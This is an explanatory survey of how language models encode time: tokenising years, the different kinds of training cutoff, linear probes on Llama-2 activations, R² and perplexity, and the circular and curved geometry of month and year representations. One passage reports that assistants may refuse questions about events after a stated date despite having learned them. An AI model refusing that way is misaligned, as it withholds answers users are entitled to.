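# How language models represent time, dates and their own training cutoff

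## Training cutoffs and the methods for reading a model's activations

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text that ends at some date, the training cutoff. People then use the same model for months or years, so its answers can become outdated. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *LLMLagBench*. They indirectly asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for intervention. The answer was based on older American standards, omitted a stricter European limit from February 2024, and included no warning that it might be out of date.

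Financial researchers have the opposite worry. In a backtest, a model forecasts past events from documents available at the time, and the forecast is worthless as evidence if the model's training text already contained the outcome. This problem led Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) to build a bank of 9,000 dated questions in *FinCutBench*. In both cases the user needs to know what the model has stored about time, and can examine either the text the model produces or the numbers it computes while producing it.

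### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser splits it into tokens. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary of whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks and short runs of digits. The model uses the text so far to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, the software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it and repeats the computation.

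A year often takes more than one token. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, note that OLMo 2, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, splits "2002" into "200" and "2". A model that splits years this way produces the decade first and then the final digit.

Other tokenisers cut in worse places. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, tried the string 10271606, for 27 October 1606, on a range of them. Llama 3 and GPT-4o cut it into "102", "716" and "06", so that the middle piece mixes the day with the year, while Qwen and Gemma models use single digits. To compare tokenisers, they defined a fragmentation ratio that is 0 when the cuts fall between day, month and year and rises with split components, lost separators and surplus tokens. Averaged over dates from several periods it was 0.29 for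 Llama 3, 0.55 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama 2. (They set the weights of these penalties themselves; *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the ratio to several languages and fits the weights to human judgements of severity.)

Bhatia and colleagues report that heavier fragmentation is associated with accuracy losses of up to 10 points on uncommon dates. Fragmentation is very unlikely to be the main influence on accuracy, though, because in their results Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 57% over three date tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger model whose tokeniser fragments dates much less, averaged 50%.

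Inside the model, each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, which the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as an addition:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the vector at each position separately. From here on, "activation" means this vector for one token at one layer. In the Llama-2 models it has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on model size.

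The layer at which researchers read an activation matters for dates. When "2002" is split into the tokens "200" and "2", the "2" enters the model as the same vector as any other "2". Its activation can represent a particular year only after an attention step has brought in information from the "200". For the same reason, researchers who want the date of an event usually read the activation at the last token of the event's name, where information from the whole name is available.

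### Base models and post-training

Developers train language models in phases, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may well continue with a second question, as a list of exam questions would. Post-training turns the base model into one that follows instructions. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on examples of requests with good answers. Anthropic (2026) reports that it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large and diverse datasets, then did substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant.

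The distinction between pretraining and post-training matters for dates because each phase uses its own text, which may end in a different month. Pretraining may also have several stages, as with OLMo 2, which trained on a large general web collection and then on a smaller curated one. Post-training can also hide knowledge the model gained in pretraining. Pęzik and colleagues point out that an assistant may refuse questions about events after a stated date even though its pretraining text covered them, so they count refusals separately from wrong answers. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

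### Five dates that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer releases a model named Heron in the spring of 2025, and someone is still using it in October 2026. Heron and these dates are invented.

| Date | Definition | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Documented cutoff | The date at which the developer says the training data ends | December 2024 |
| Effective cutoff | The date at which the model's demonstrated knowledge of a subject or source ends | August 2024 for football results, 2023 for tax rules |
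| Self-reported cutoff | The cutoff date the model gives when a user asks for it | October 2023 |
| Year treated as the present | The year that the model's wording or answers imply is now | 2024 |
| Date of use | The date on the user's calendar | October 2026 |

Each mismatch causes a different mistake. A user with a tax question gets the 2023 rules, although the documentation gives a date at the end of 2024. A user who trusts the self-reported cutoff disregards ten months of accurate football results. If a user asks the age of someone born in January 2000, Heron may answer 24 when the person is 26, an error that isn't caused by missing facts about the person.

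Developers do not all mean the same thing by a documented cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates per model: a "training data cutoff", which covers all the data, and an earlier or equal "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Haiku 4.5 these are July 2025 and February 2025, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 they are January 2026 and August 2025. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives only one date per model. For Haiku 4.5 it is the training data cutoff, July 2025, but for Sonnet 4.6 it is August 2025, which *Models overview* lists as the reliable knowledge cutoff. Since one company's pages can differ by five months on the same model, comparisons between companies deserve some caution. Li and colleagues say one reason they measure the boundary themselves is that vendors' dates vary in scope and definition.

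The term "effective cutoff" comes from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which defines a model's effective cutoff for a given source as the date of the version of that source the model matches most closely. A model can therefore have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia and the tax code. The paper gives the example of a layperson who takes tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose version of the tax code dates from 2022.

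A model generates its self-reported training cutoff like any other output, so the date can be wrong even when stated fluently. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, the documented and self-reported cutoffs of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were almost three years apart, and the measured cutoff fell between them.

The year a model treats as the present is harder to determine, since a user may never ask about it. Van Adrichem and colleagues measure it from the verb tense a model prefers after a given year and from its answers to direct questions. A model has no clock, so the date of use has to come from outside. Some developers put it in the system prompt, a block of instructions the model receives before the user's message.

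A sixth date, the model's release date, is useful mainly as a limit on the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats it as a strict upper bound, except where the developer later adds information through the system prompt. The bound is safe for a model whose parameters anyone can download, since the file stays the same. Pęzik and colleagues consider it less reliable for models that run only on the vendor's servers.

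### Linear probes

The dates above concern what a model puts out. To find out what its activations contain, researchers most often use a probe, a small separate model that they train to predict some property from activations while the language model itself stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds an offset:

predicted year = w · h + b

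Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the offset. w defines a direction in the space of activations, and the prediction depends only on how far along that direction an activation lies.

Suppose a toy model's activations each have two numbers. The probe has the direction (10, 0) and the offset 1900, and the name of an event produces the activation (7, 3). The probe computes the year as 10 × 7 + 0 × 3 + 1900 = 1970. Each unit of the first coordinate adds ten years to the date, and the second coordinate has no effect.

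In practice the weights have to come from examples. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names and headlines with known dates through the Llama-2 models and saved the activation at the last token for every layer. For one layer, the activations of n names form a table A with n rows, and the true dates form a column y. Ridge regression chooses the weights that make

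‖y − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖²

as small as possible. The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second is a penalty on large weights, and the number λ sets how heavy it is. The solution has a closed form, in which I is the identity matrix:

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀy

The penalty pulls the weights towards zero. Suppose that there are only two events and one coordinate, that the activations are −1 and +1, and that the dates lie 10 years before and 10 years after the average. Then AᵀA is 2 and Aᵀy is 20. Without a penalty the weight is 20/2 = 10 and the probe hits both dates exactly. With λ = 2 the weight falls to 20/4 = 5, and the probe places the events only 5 years from the average. (Measuring everything from the average, as here, is one way of dealing with the offset, which the formula leaves out.)

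A probe on Llama-2 has thousands of weights, enough to pick up accidents of the particular names in the training set. Smaller weights reduce this risk, though they make the fit to the training set worse. Gurnee and Tegmark set λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the probe on all the training examples except one, predicts the missing one, and repeats this for each example. They kept the λ with the smallest errors, then scored the probe on names they had not used to fit it.

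A more flexible probe might predict better than a linear one, but it can also compute the property itself from other information, so its success reveals little about the language model. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using the simplest probe that works, together with a control from earlier work by Hewitt and Liang, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, the original result reflects the probe's own ability to fit labels.

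### R² and perplexity

The usual score for a probe that predicts dates is R², the share of the variation in the true dates that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true dates from their average)

A probe's R² is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no more accurate than predicting the average date for every event. On new data, a probe can do worse than this baseline and score below 0. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe on the largest Llama-2 model reached 0.84 for the death years of historical figures.

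R² depends on both the size of the errors and the spread of the dates. If three events date from 1950, 1970 and 1990 and the probe predicts 1955, 1970 and 1985, the squared errors add up to 50, the squared distances from the average date add up to 800, and R² is 1 − 50/800, or about 0.94. If the events instead date from 2010, 2015 and 2020 and the probe makes the same errors, it predicts 2015 every time, both sums are 50, and R² is 0. So a lower R² on a decade of news headlines than on three thousand years of history does not necessarily mean larger errors in years.

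Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text, and it needs no probe. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually occurred. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity means that the text came as little surprise.

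Cheng and colleagues estimated a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia by computing its perplexity on successive monthly versions of the same articles and taking the month with the lowest value. They compared months only within a single model, because raw perplexities of unrelated models are not comparable. The method requires the model's probabilities, which vendors of closed models often withhold.

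### Decoding a date and using it

A successful probe shows that a researcher can decode the date from the activation, but not that the model uses it. Suppose that the later layers of the toy model depend only on the second coordinate. The probe still reads 1970 from (7, 3), and may be correct for every event in the test set, even though the first coordinate has no effect on the output. Barez and colleagues describe such leftovers from earlier processing as a real possibility. They add that a probe may be tracking something that is only correlated with the property. A probe for dates might, for instance, rely on signs that a name is old-fashioned.

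Activations hold information that doesn't appear in the model's output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer from the activations when the model's output was false. This makes probing useful, but it also means that a probe's result can't be taken as a description of the model's behaviour.

A probe's failure is even harder to interpret. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues against taking a low score as a sign that the property is absent, because the information may be there in a form that the probe cannot extract. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often make this inference.

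To learn whether a model uses a date, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes too. Such a causal intervention can take the form of an erasure. Amnesic probing, as Barez and colleagues describe it, removes from the activation whatever lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

In the toy case, h · w is 70 and ‖w‖² is 100, so the subtraction removes 0.7 × (10, 0) = (7, 0) and leaves (0, 3). The probe now returns 1900 for every event. If the model gets worse at questions about when things happened, the erased component was contributing to its answers.

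Activation patching puts in a different date instead. Suppose a second event has the activation (2, 5), which the probe places in 1920. The researcher copies its first coordinate into the run for the first event, which gives (2, 3), and lets the remaining layers finish. If the model now names the American president of 1920 instead of the president of 1970, the later layers use the date carried by the patched coordinate. In steering, a related method, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation and checks whether the output moves earlier or later.

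Interventions can also mislead. A model may hold the same information in several places, so it may still use the date even if erasing it from one place has no effect. Erasure can also damage other information that lies along the same direction, and steering can produce the expected change through a mechanism that the unaltered model never uses. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence that a direction influences the output, but not as an explanation of how the model arrives at its answer.

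## Reading dates from activations with linear probes

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether a language model that learns to predict the next token learns only an enormous number of surface correlations or also builds a compact model of the world behind the text. In a study published that year, Gurnee and Tegmark took the second idea literally and tried to extract a map and a timeline from the activations of Llama-2. Several later studies of dates in activations reuse their data or method.

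### Three datasets, from millennia to a decade

Gurnee and Tegmark's widest-ranging time dataset contains 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, including Cleopatra and Carl Sagan, each labeled with their year of death. They kept the 350 most famous people from each decade, using the index of a person's Wikidata entry as an admittedly imperfect measure of fame.

The art dataset contains 31,321 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. It leaves out works whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, since a model may know nothing about them. Many titles are generic, so the input includes the creator, as in "Stephen King's It". A probe fitted on one Queen song could then date another from the band's name alone, so the training and test sets share no creators.

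The third dataset holds 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. To find headlines that describe an event with a date, Gurnee and Tegmark took only articles from the first ten pages of the print edition and from five desks that cover current events, and dropped every headline with a question mark.

They fitted a last-token ridge probe to each layer of the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter Llama-2 base models and of six smaller models from the open Pythia family.

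### Scores by layer, size and type of probe

On all three datasets, R² on unseen names rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. So the early layers make a name's date readable to a linear probe. Larger models scored higher, and the Llama-2 models scored far higher than the Pythia models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the gap between Llama-2 and Pythia arose because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

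At 60% of the way through the layers, the scores were as follows.

| Llama-2 model | Probe | Figures | Art | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | linear | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| 7B | nonlinear | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.467 |
| 13B | linear | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| 13B | nonlinear | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.656 |
| 70B | linear | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |
| 70B | nonlinear | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe is a small neural network with 256 neurons. If the activations held dates in a form that a weighted sum largely misses, this probe should predict them much better than the linear one. Its largest gain over the linear probe is 0.014, and on the headlines with the 7B model it scores almost 0.1 lower, probably because it overfits. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent time linearly, or at the very least that a linear probe can decode it.

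These scores are easier to judge as errors in years. With at most 350 people per decade, the 37,539 people must span at least 107 decades, so the standard deviation of their death years is at least 310 years. An R² of 0.835 then gives a root-mean-square error of at least 310 × √(1 − 0.835), or about 125 years. Large misses weigh heavily in this average, so the error for most people may be smaller. If the headlines are spread evenly across their eleven years, their standard deviation is 3.2 years and an R² of 0.746 corresponds to an error of about 1.6 years, so they probably have the smallest errors of any dataset despite having the lowest R².

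### Checks on the wording around a name

Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes read dates about as well from a name alone as when a question such as "What was the release date of" came before it. This makes sense for a model that predicts text from left to right. Almost anything can follow a name, so it helps to have the relevant facts available before any question appears.

Gurnee and Tegmark were surprised by how much ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores. Writing the name in capitals also lowered them, probably because capitals make it harder for the model to assemble the name from its tokens, but the drop was smaller. So the date a probe reads isn't fixed by the name alone, and noise in the context can obscure it.

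For headlines, they also added a full stop and probed the activation there instead of at the last word, which was the only change that clearly improved the scores. In the headline "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", the clue to the date is "Socially Distanced", which comes long before the last word, "Hajj", which fits any year. The gain suggests that the model collects some summary of a sentence at the full stop.

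### Held-out periods, held-out types and fewer dimensions

The remaining checks concern what the probe itself might have learned from its training examples. For two of them, Gurnee and Tegmark used a measure they call proximity error. Suppose the probe dates "Bohemian Rhapsody", released in 1975, to 1979. The proximity error is the share of test works that the probe dates less than four years from 1975. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and averages 0.5 for random ones.

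In the first check, they removed a whole period (a century for the figures, a decade for the art, or a year for the headlines) from the probe's training data and tested the probe on that period. In the second, they did the same with a whole type of item, such as all books or all films. The table gives the average errors for Llama-2 70B.

| Dataset | Period included | Period held out | Type included | Type held out |
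|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Art | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Removing a period from the training data had little effect on the probe's error, but removing a country from the world map more than doubled it, from 0.071 to 0.164. One likely reason is that most of the removed periods have training examples on both sides, so the probe only has to interpolate between them.

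Leaving one type out of the probe's training data tests whether the probe relies on one direction for the dates of films and another for the dates of books. For historical figures, this made no difference, which is evidence for a shared direction. For art, the error rose by more than two thirds, but the predictions for the held-out type still correlated well with the true order. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that the probe gets the overall offset wrong because films, books and songs are distributed differently over the decades.

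A probe with thousands of weights could memorise particular names, so their last check used smaller probes. They reduced each activation to its principal components, the few directions along which the activations in a dataset vary most, and fitted probes with a hundredth to a thousandth as many weights. As they added components, the predictions were soon in roughly the right order, but R² improved much more slowly. They conclude that time explains enough of the variation to appear among the top dozen components, and that the probe needs its extra weights to convert the model's own scale into calendar years.

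### Could the probe be building the timeline itself?

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a more basic worry about their own result. The model might have no timeline, only a separate yes-or-no feature for each decade, such as "from the 1960s" or "from the 1970s". A linear probe could give these features the weights 1965, 1975 and so on, add them up, and place every work at the middle of its decade. The order of the decades would then exist only in the probe, which would have learned it from the labels.

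For dates spread evenly over 70 years, a probe that always predicted the middle of the correct decade would have an R² of 1 − (10/70)², or 0.98, well above the 0.885 that the real probe achieved. A high R² therefore doesn't show that a probe can distinguish dates within a decade.

Holding out whole decades tests this more directly. A probe trained without any works from the 1980s would not learn to give a "1980s" feature the weight 1985, so it should scatter those works or misplace them all. Error rose only slightly, which is evidence against features that match decades exactly. It doesn't rule out features with other boundaries, such as one for the disco years, which would get part of its weight from works of the late 1970s. Gurnee and Tegmark concede this and call their evidence weak. They guess that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several levels of detail and represents each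 date as a mixture of the nearest ones.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, examined this question in Llama-2 7B using 29,503 works from the same art data. An ordinary probe predicts the year itself. Modell's method searches for the smooth function of the year that a linear probe can predict best, then for the next best function that is uncorrelated with those already found.

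At every layer, the best function was very close to the year itself. This supports the original choice of target, because the search could have found a different scale. Other functions were also readable, so the dates trace a curve through several dimensions instead of a straight line. When Modell rotated the top five functions to make each one as sparse as possible, they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.44.

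The method determines the functions only up to a rotation, so an axis that roughly tracks calendar time and a set of decade features can both describe the same few dimensions. The probe can't show which of these, if either, the later layers use.

Researchers have found features for particular years with another method, the transcoder. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate one MLP part of a model using many units, only a few of which are active at a time, so that researchers can inspect them one by one. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) reports some features in layers 4 to 7 that respond to years in general, such as "years starting with 20", and others from layer 4 onwards that respond to one period, such as 2020. The general and specific features overlap in the same layers, which the paper interprets as parallel processing rather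 than a narrowing from century to year. A linear probe could combine these features to read a date. However, many of them respond to a year written in the text, which is easier to identify than the date of a song that the text only names.

### Written dates in newer models

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* covers models from 2023 and names in English. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* extends probing to Qwen 3, Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo and other newer families, and to English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. Its linear probes predict the year, month and day from written dates such as 2023-07-03, with years from 1990 to 2024. The paper compares the probes' R² for each model with the model's accuracy on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events.

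Across models, probe R² correlated with accuracy at 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but only 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa. Of the date components, the year generally had the R² that correlated most closely with accuracy. A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models gave similar results. In English, German and Chinese, the coefficient for probe R² was 0.087 and that for date fragmentation was close to zero. In Arabic and Hausa, fragmentation mattered more, with a coefficient of −0.126.

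This links a probe's score to the model's accuracy, which the 2023 study did not do. The link is a correlation, as the paper acknowledges, and a better-trained model may have both a cleaner year axis and better arithmetic without one causing the other. Part of the variation in accuracy may also come from how well a model performs when it has to answer directly, because Qwen 3 14B averaged only 16.8% over the five languages even though the much smaller Qwen 3 4B averaged 41.5%.

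Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, probed for the distance between two years instead of a single date. They asked ten post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to rate the similarity of about 500,000 pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. They fitted linear probes to each layer's activation at the last prompt token. One probe predicted the difference between the logarithms of the two years, which treats them as ordinary numbers. Another predicted their distance on a scale centred on 2025, which shrinks gaps far from that year. On this scale, 1525 and 1535 are 0.02 apart, while 2010 and 2020 are 1.10 apart.

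The numerical distance was readable in early layers. In the larger models, the distance centred on 2025 became more readable in deeper layers, and in the Qwen models the numerical distance then became less readable. These models therefore represent a year as more than a position on an evenly spaced line, and the best description depends on the layer.

Two features of the design limit this result. Li, Yao and colleagues fixed the centre at 2025 instead of estimating it in the probes, so the scores can't show that 2025 fits better than 2015. The model also prepares its rating at the last token, so a probe on a late layer may be picking up the answer the model is about to give. That answer would follow the same pattern as the ratings regardless of what the model had stored about the years.

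### A time axis without a trained probe

All these probes need activations, which vendors of closed models don't provide. But many vendors sell embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single output vector for use in search. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for dates in those vectors without fitting any weights.

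Their procedure takes a few early texts and a few late ones as seeds. The sum of the late vectors minus the sum of the early vectors defines a time axis, and the score of any other text is the cosine similarity between its vector and this axis. They compared the resulting order with the true one using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

With three pairs of seeds, voyage-lite-01 reached a τ of 0.79 on State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, which means it put about 90% of the pairs of speeches in the right order. OpenAI's ada-002 reached 0.59. There are only about thirty speeches, and the results varied a good deal with which ones were included. The τ for voyage-lite-01 rose to 0.87 with Republican presidents alone and fell to 0.71 with Democrats alone, while ada-002 did better on each party separately than on both together.

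Feuerstein and colleagues ran a larger test on a major newspaper's world news from May 2020 to October 2025, with one average vector per day. They compared seeds from the start and end of the period with randomly chosen seeds. The correlation was high when they sorted the random seeds by date, but much lower when they assigned them to "early" and "late" at random. So the order doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the first and last weeks, and chance doesn't explain it.

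The axis ordered days that lay between its early and late seeds, but an axis built from earlier days failed to order later ones, and vice versa. An axis built from seeds close to the target dates also worked better than one built for the whole period. Feuerstein and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the vectors track the drift of topics in the news, not time in the abstract. In preliminary tests, the axis still ordered the days after they masked years, events and people's names.

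This partly confirms the 2023 result. Commercial models have a direction for time, and finding it does not require thousands of fitted weights. However, the failure outside the seed period reveals a gap in the earlier checks. When Gurnee and Tegmark removed a decade of art from the training data, the probe had usually been trained on decades both before and after it. Their average error therefore mostly measures interpolation and provides little evidence about whether a probe could date works from after its last training example.

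### How much the wording alone gives away

Because topics drift over time, the probe may be picking up cues in the wording, which would be a simpler explanation for part of every score in this field. A reader can date a headline about socially distanced pilgrims to within a year or two, and can easily tell that "Blanche of Castile" is not a twentieth-century name.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far this goes. The idea is to compare a probe with a floor, the best R² that simple predictors achieve from a surface description of the input, here counts of short letter and word sequences. The score then becomes a share of the room above the floor:

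share = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best R² achievable from the full input. Garg sets it to 1 because its true value for dates is unknown. The shares below are Garg's for the 2023 probes, and solving the formula with them gives the floors.

| Dataset | Floor | Share, Llama-2 7B | Share, Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | about 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Art | 0.15 or less | at least 0.75 | at least 0.75 |
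| Headlines | about 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

For the 7B model, probes reached almost the same R² on historical figures and art, 0.785 and 0.788, but the art result is much stronger evidence that the model represents dates. Surface cues in the input alone give an R² of about 0.60 for when a person died, but almost zero for when a song came out. The result for headlines is the weakest evidence of the three, since the wording alone can account for most of its R² of 0.564.

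Model size also looks more important in this comparison. From 7B to 70B, the R² for headlines rises by about a third, but the amount by which it exceeds the floor more than doubles.

The shares are approximate. Some headlines contain too little information for anyone to date them, so the true ceiling is below 1 and the true shares are higher. A method that read the surface text better would raise the floor and lower the shares.

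Other work suggests that models represent the dates of historical figures only coarsely. *Concept Incongruence* (2025), a study of models role-playing dead people, includes death-year probes on Llama. On a narrower range of years, the correlation between predicted and true values fell below 0.3, and the paper concludes that the model captures the broad order of deaths but not the precise year. Narrowing the range lowers correlations in general, but an error of about a century would also produce this result. A probe with that error could separate Cleopatra from Carl Sagan but not two people of the same generation. The paper also reports that probes for whether a person was alive or dead in a given year, from 30 years before the death to 30 years after it, found no linear boundary. Each of these probes had fewer than 400 training examples, which is few for activations of this size, so this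 failure is weaker evidence than the low correlations.

Letter and word counts are still a modest baseline, because they contain nothing about how people use a name in other texts. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses a stronger baseline, static word embeddings, which give each word or name one fixed vector learned from the words around it.

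## How much of the timeline comes from word statistics

Any dates in static word embeddings must come from statistics about which words occur near each other. If a probe can recover dates from these embeddings as well as from a language model, its success isn't evidence that the model represents more than those statistics. It isn't obvious why the statistics should contain a timeline. The most complete explanation starts from the shapes that months and years form inside models.

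### Loops and bending curves

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year, with December next to January.

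Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted such activations in three dimensions instead of two. The months in Mistral 7B still formed a loop, but it rose and fell through the third dimension. The years from 1900 to 1999, in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, formed an open curve that bent through all three dimensions.

To test whether the years lie along this curve in order, they linked each year's point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path along these links from 1900 to every other year. Ranking the years by this distance gave an order whose correlation with the true one was 0.97 by Kendall's τ and over 0.99 by Spearman's ρ. A τ of 0.97 means that more than 98% of pairs of years are in the right order.

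However, recent years lie further apart along the curve than early ones. Distances along it fit a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. Modell and colleagues took 2019 from GPT-2's release date instead of estimating it, so the fit doesn't show that 2019 works better than, say, 2015.

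### Why a linear probe can read a curve

A linear probe works if the curve advances steadily in at least one direction, however much it bends in the others.

Suppose a toy model represents a date z, from 0 at the start of a century to 1 at the end, as the two numbers (z, √(1 − z²)). The dates 0, 0.6 and 1 then have the activations (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), which lie on a quarter circle. A probe with the weights (1, 0) still returns the exact date.

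Modell and colleagues suggest that the bends are useful to a model. The step from one layer to the next relies heavily on weighted sums, which can produce little besides z if the activation holds only z. If the curve also bends through a dimension that holds z², the next layer can produce any mixture of z and z², such as a value that peaks in the middle of the century. This agrees with the later finding that several functions of a song's release year are linearly readable in Llama-2 7B.

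### From word counts to sine waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive both the loop and the open curve from one assumption about text. They start by counting how often each pair of words occurs within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. Let P_ij be the probability of the pair and P_i and P_j the probabilities of the separate words. The normalised co-occurrence is

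M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

This is 0 if the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, about 0.67 if they appear together twice as often, and about −0.67 if they appear together half as often.

The assumption is that M for two dates depends only on the interval between them, so January and February should co-occur as strongly as November and December. This holds approximately. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) found that in a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words, the average M for each interval predicted the values for individual pairs of months with an R² of 0.87.

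Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that training word2vec, a standard algorithm for static embeddings, is approximately a search for vectors whose dot products reproduce M. If the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, they can't reproduce every entry, so they keep only the strongest patterns in M. Each pattern is an eigenvector, a list with one number per word that multiplication by M only rescales. The rescaling factor is the eigenvalue λ. When the list is scaled to length 1, a word's coordinate along the pattern is its number in the list times √λ.

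What remains is to find the patterns. Take an invented case with the four seasons, in which M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones. Try the list (1, 0, −1, 0) for winter, spring, summer and autumn:

- The row for winter gives 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + (−0.4) × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = 1.4.
- The row for spring gives 0.2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) + (−0.4) × 0 = 0.
- The rows for summer and autumn give −1.4 and 0 in the same way.

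The result is 1.4 times the original list, so the list is a pattern with eigenvalue 1.4. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue. Together they place the seasons on a circle, with winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84). A weaker pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has eigenvalue 0.2. It raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues find the same saddle in real month embeddings.

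The first two lists are a cosine and a sine wave, sampled four times a year. The same thing happens with twelve months and any values of M, provided these depend only on the interval. Write C(d) for the value at an interval of d months, and let the wave be cos(θm) for month m, where θ is n twelfths of a full turn. The row for month m multiplied by the wave gives

Σ C(d) cos(θ(m + d)) = cos(θm) Σ C(d) cos(θd) − sin(θm) Σ C(d) sin(θd)

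where the sums run over all intervals d. The last sum is zero, because d months forward count the same as d months back and the sine changes sign between them. What is left is the original wave times a constant. So the symmetry alone produces waves, and the actual word counts only decide how large each one is.

In the Wikipedia data, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially as the interval grows. Karkada and colleagues model it as exp(−Δ/σ), on a scale where the year has length 2, and add the contributions of the same months in earlier and later years. For a large number of evenly spaced dates, the wave with n cycles per year then has the amplitude

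a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

apart from a factor that is the same for every wave. For illustration, take σ = 0.5, which means that the association drops to 37% over three months. The amplitudes for one, two and three cycles per year are then about 0.54, 0.30 and 0.21. The slowest pair of waves draws the circle and the faster ones bend it, which is why a two-dimensional plot shows a clean ring and a three-dimensional plot shows ripples.

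Historical years don't wrap around, so their waves don't have to complete a whole number of cycles. With the same σ, the slowest wave goes through about three quarters of a cycle between the first year and the last, so the years form an open curve.

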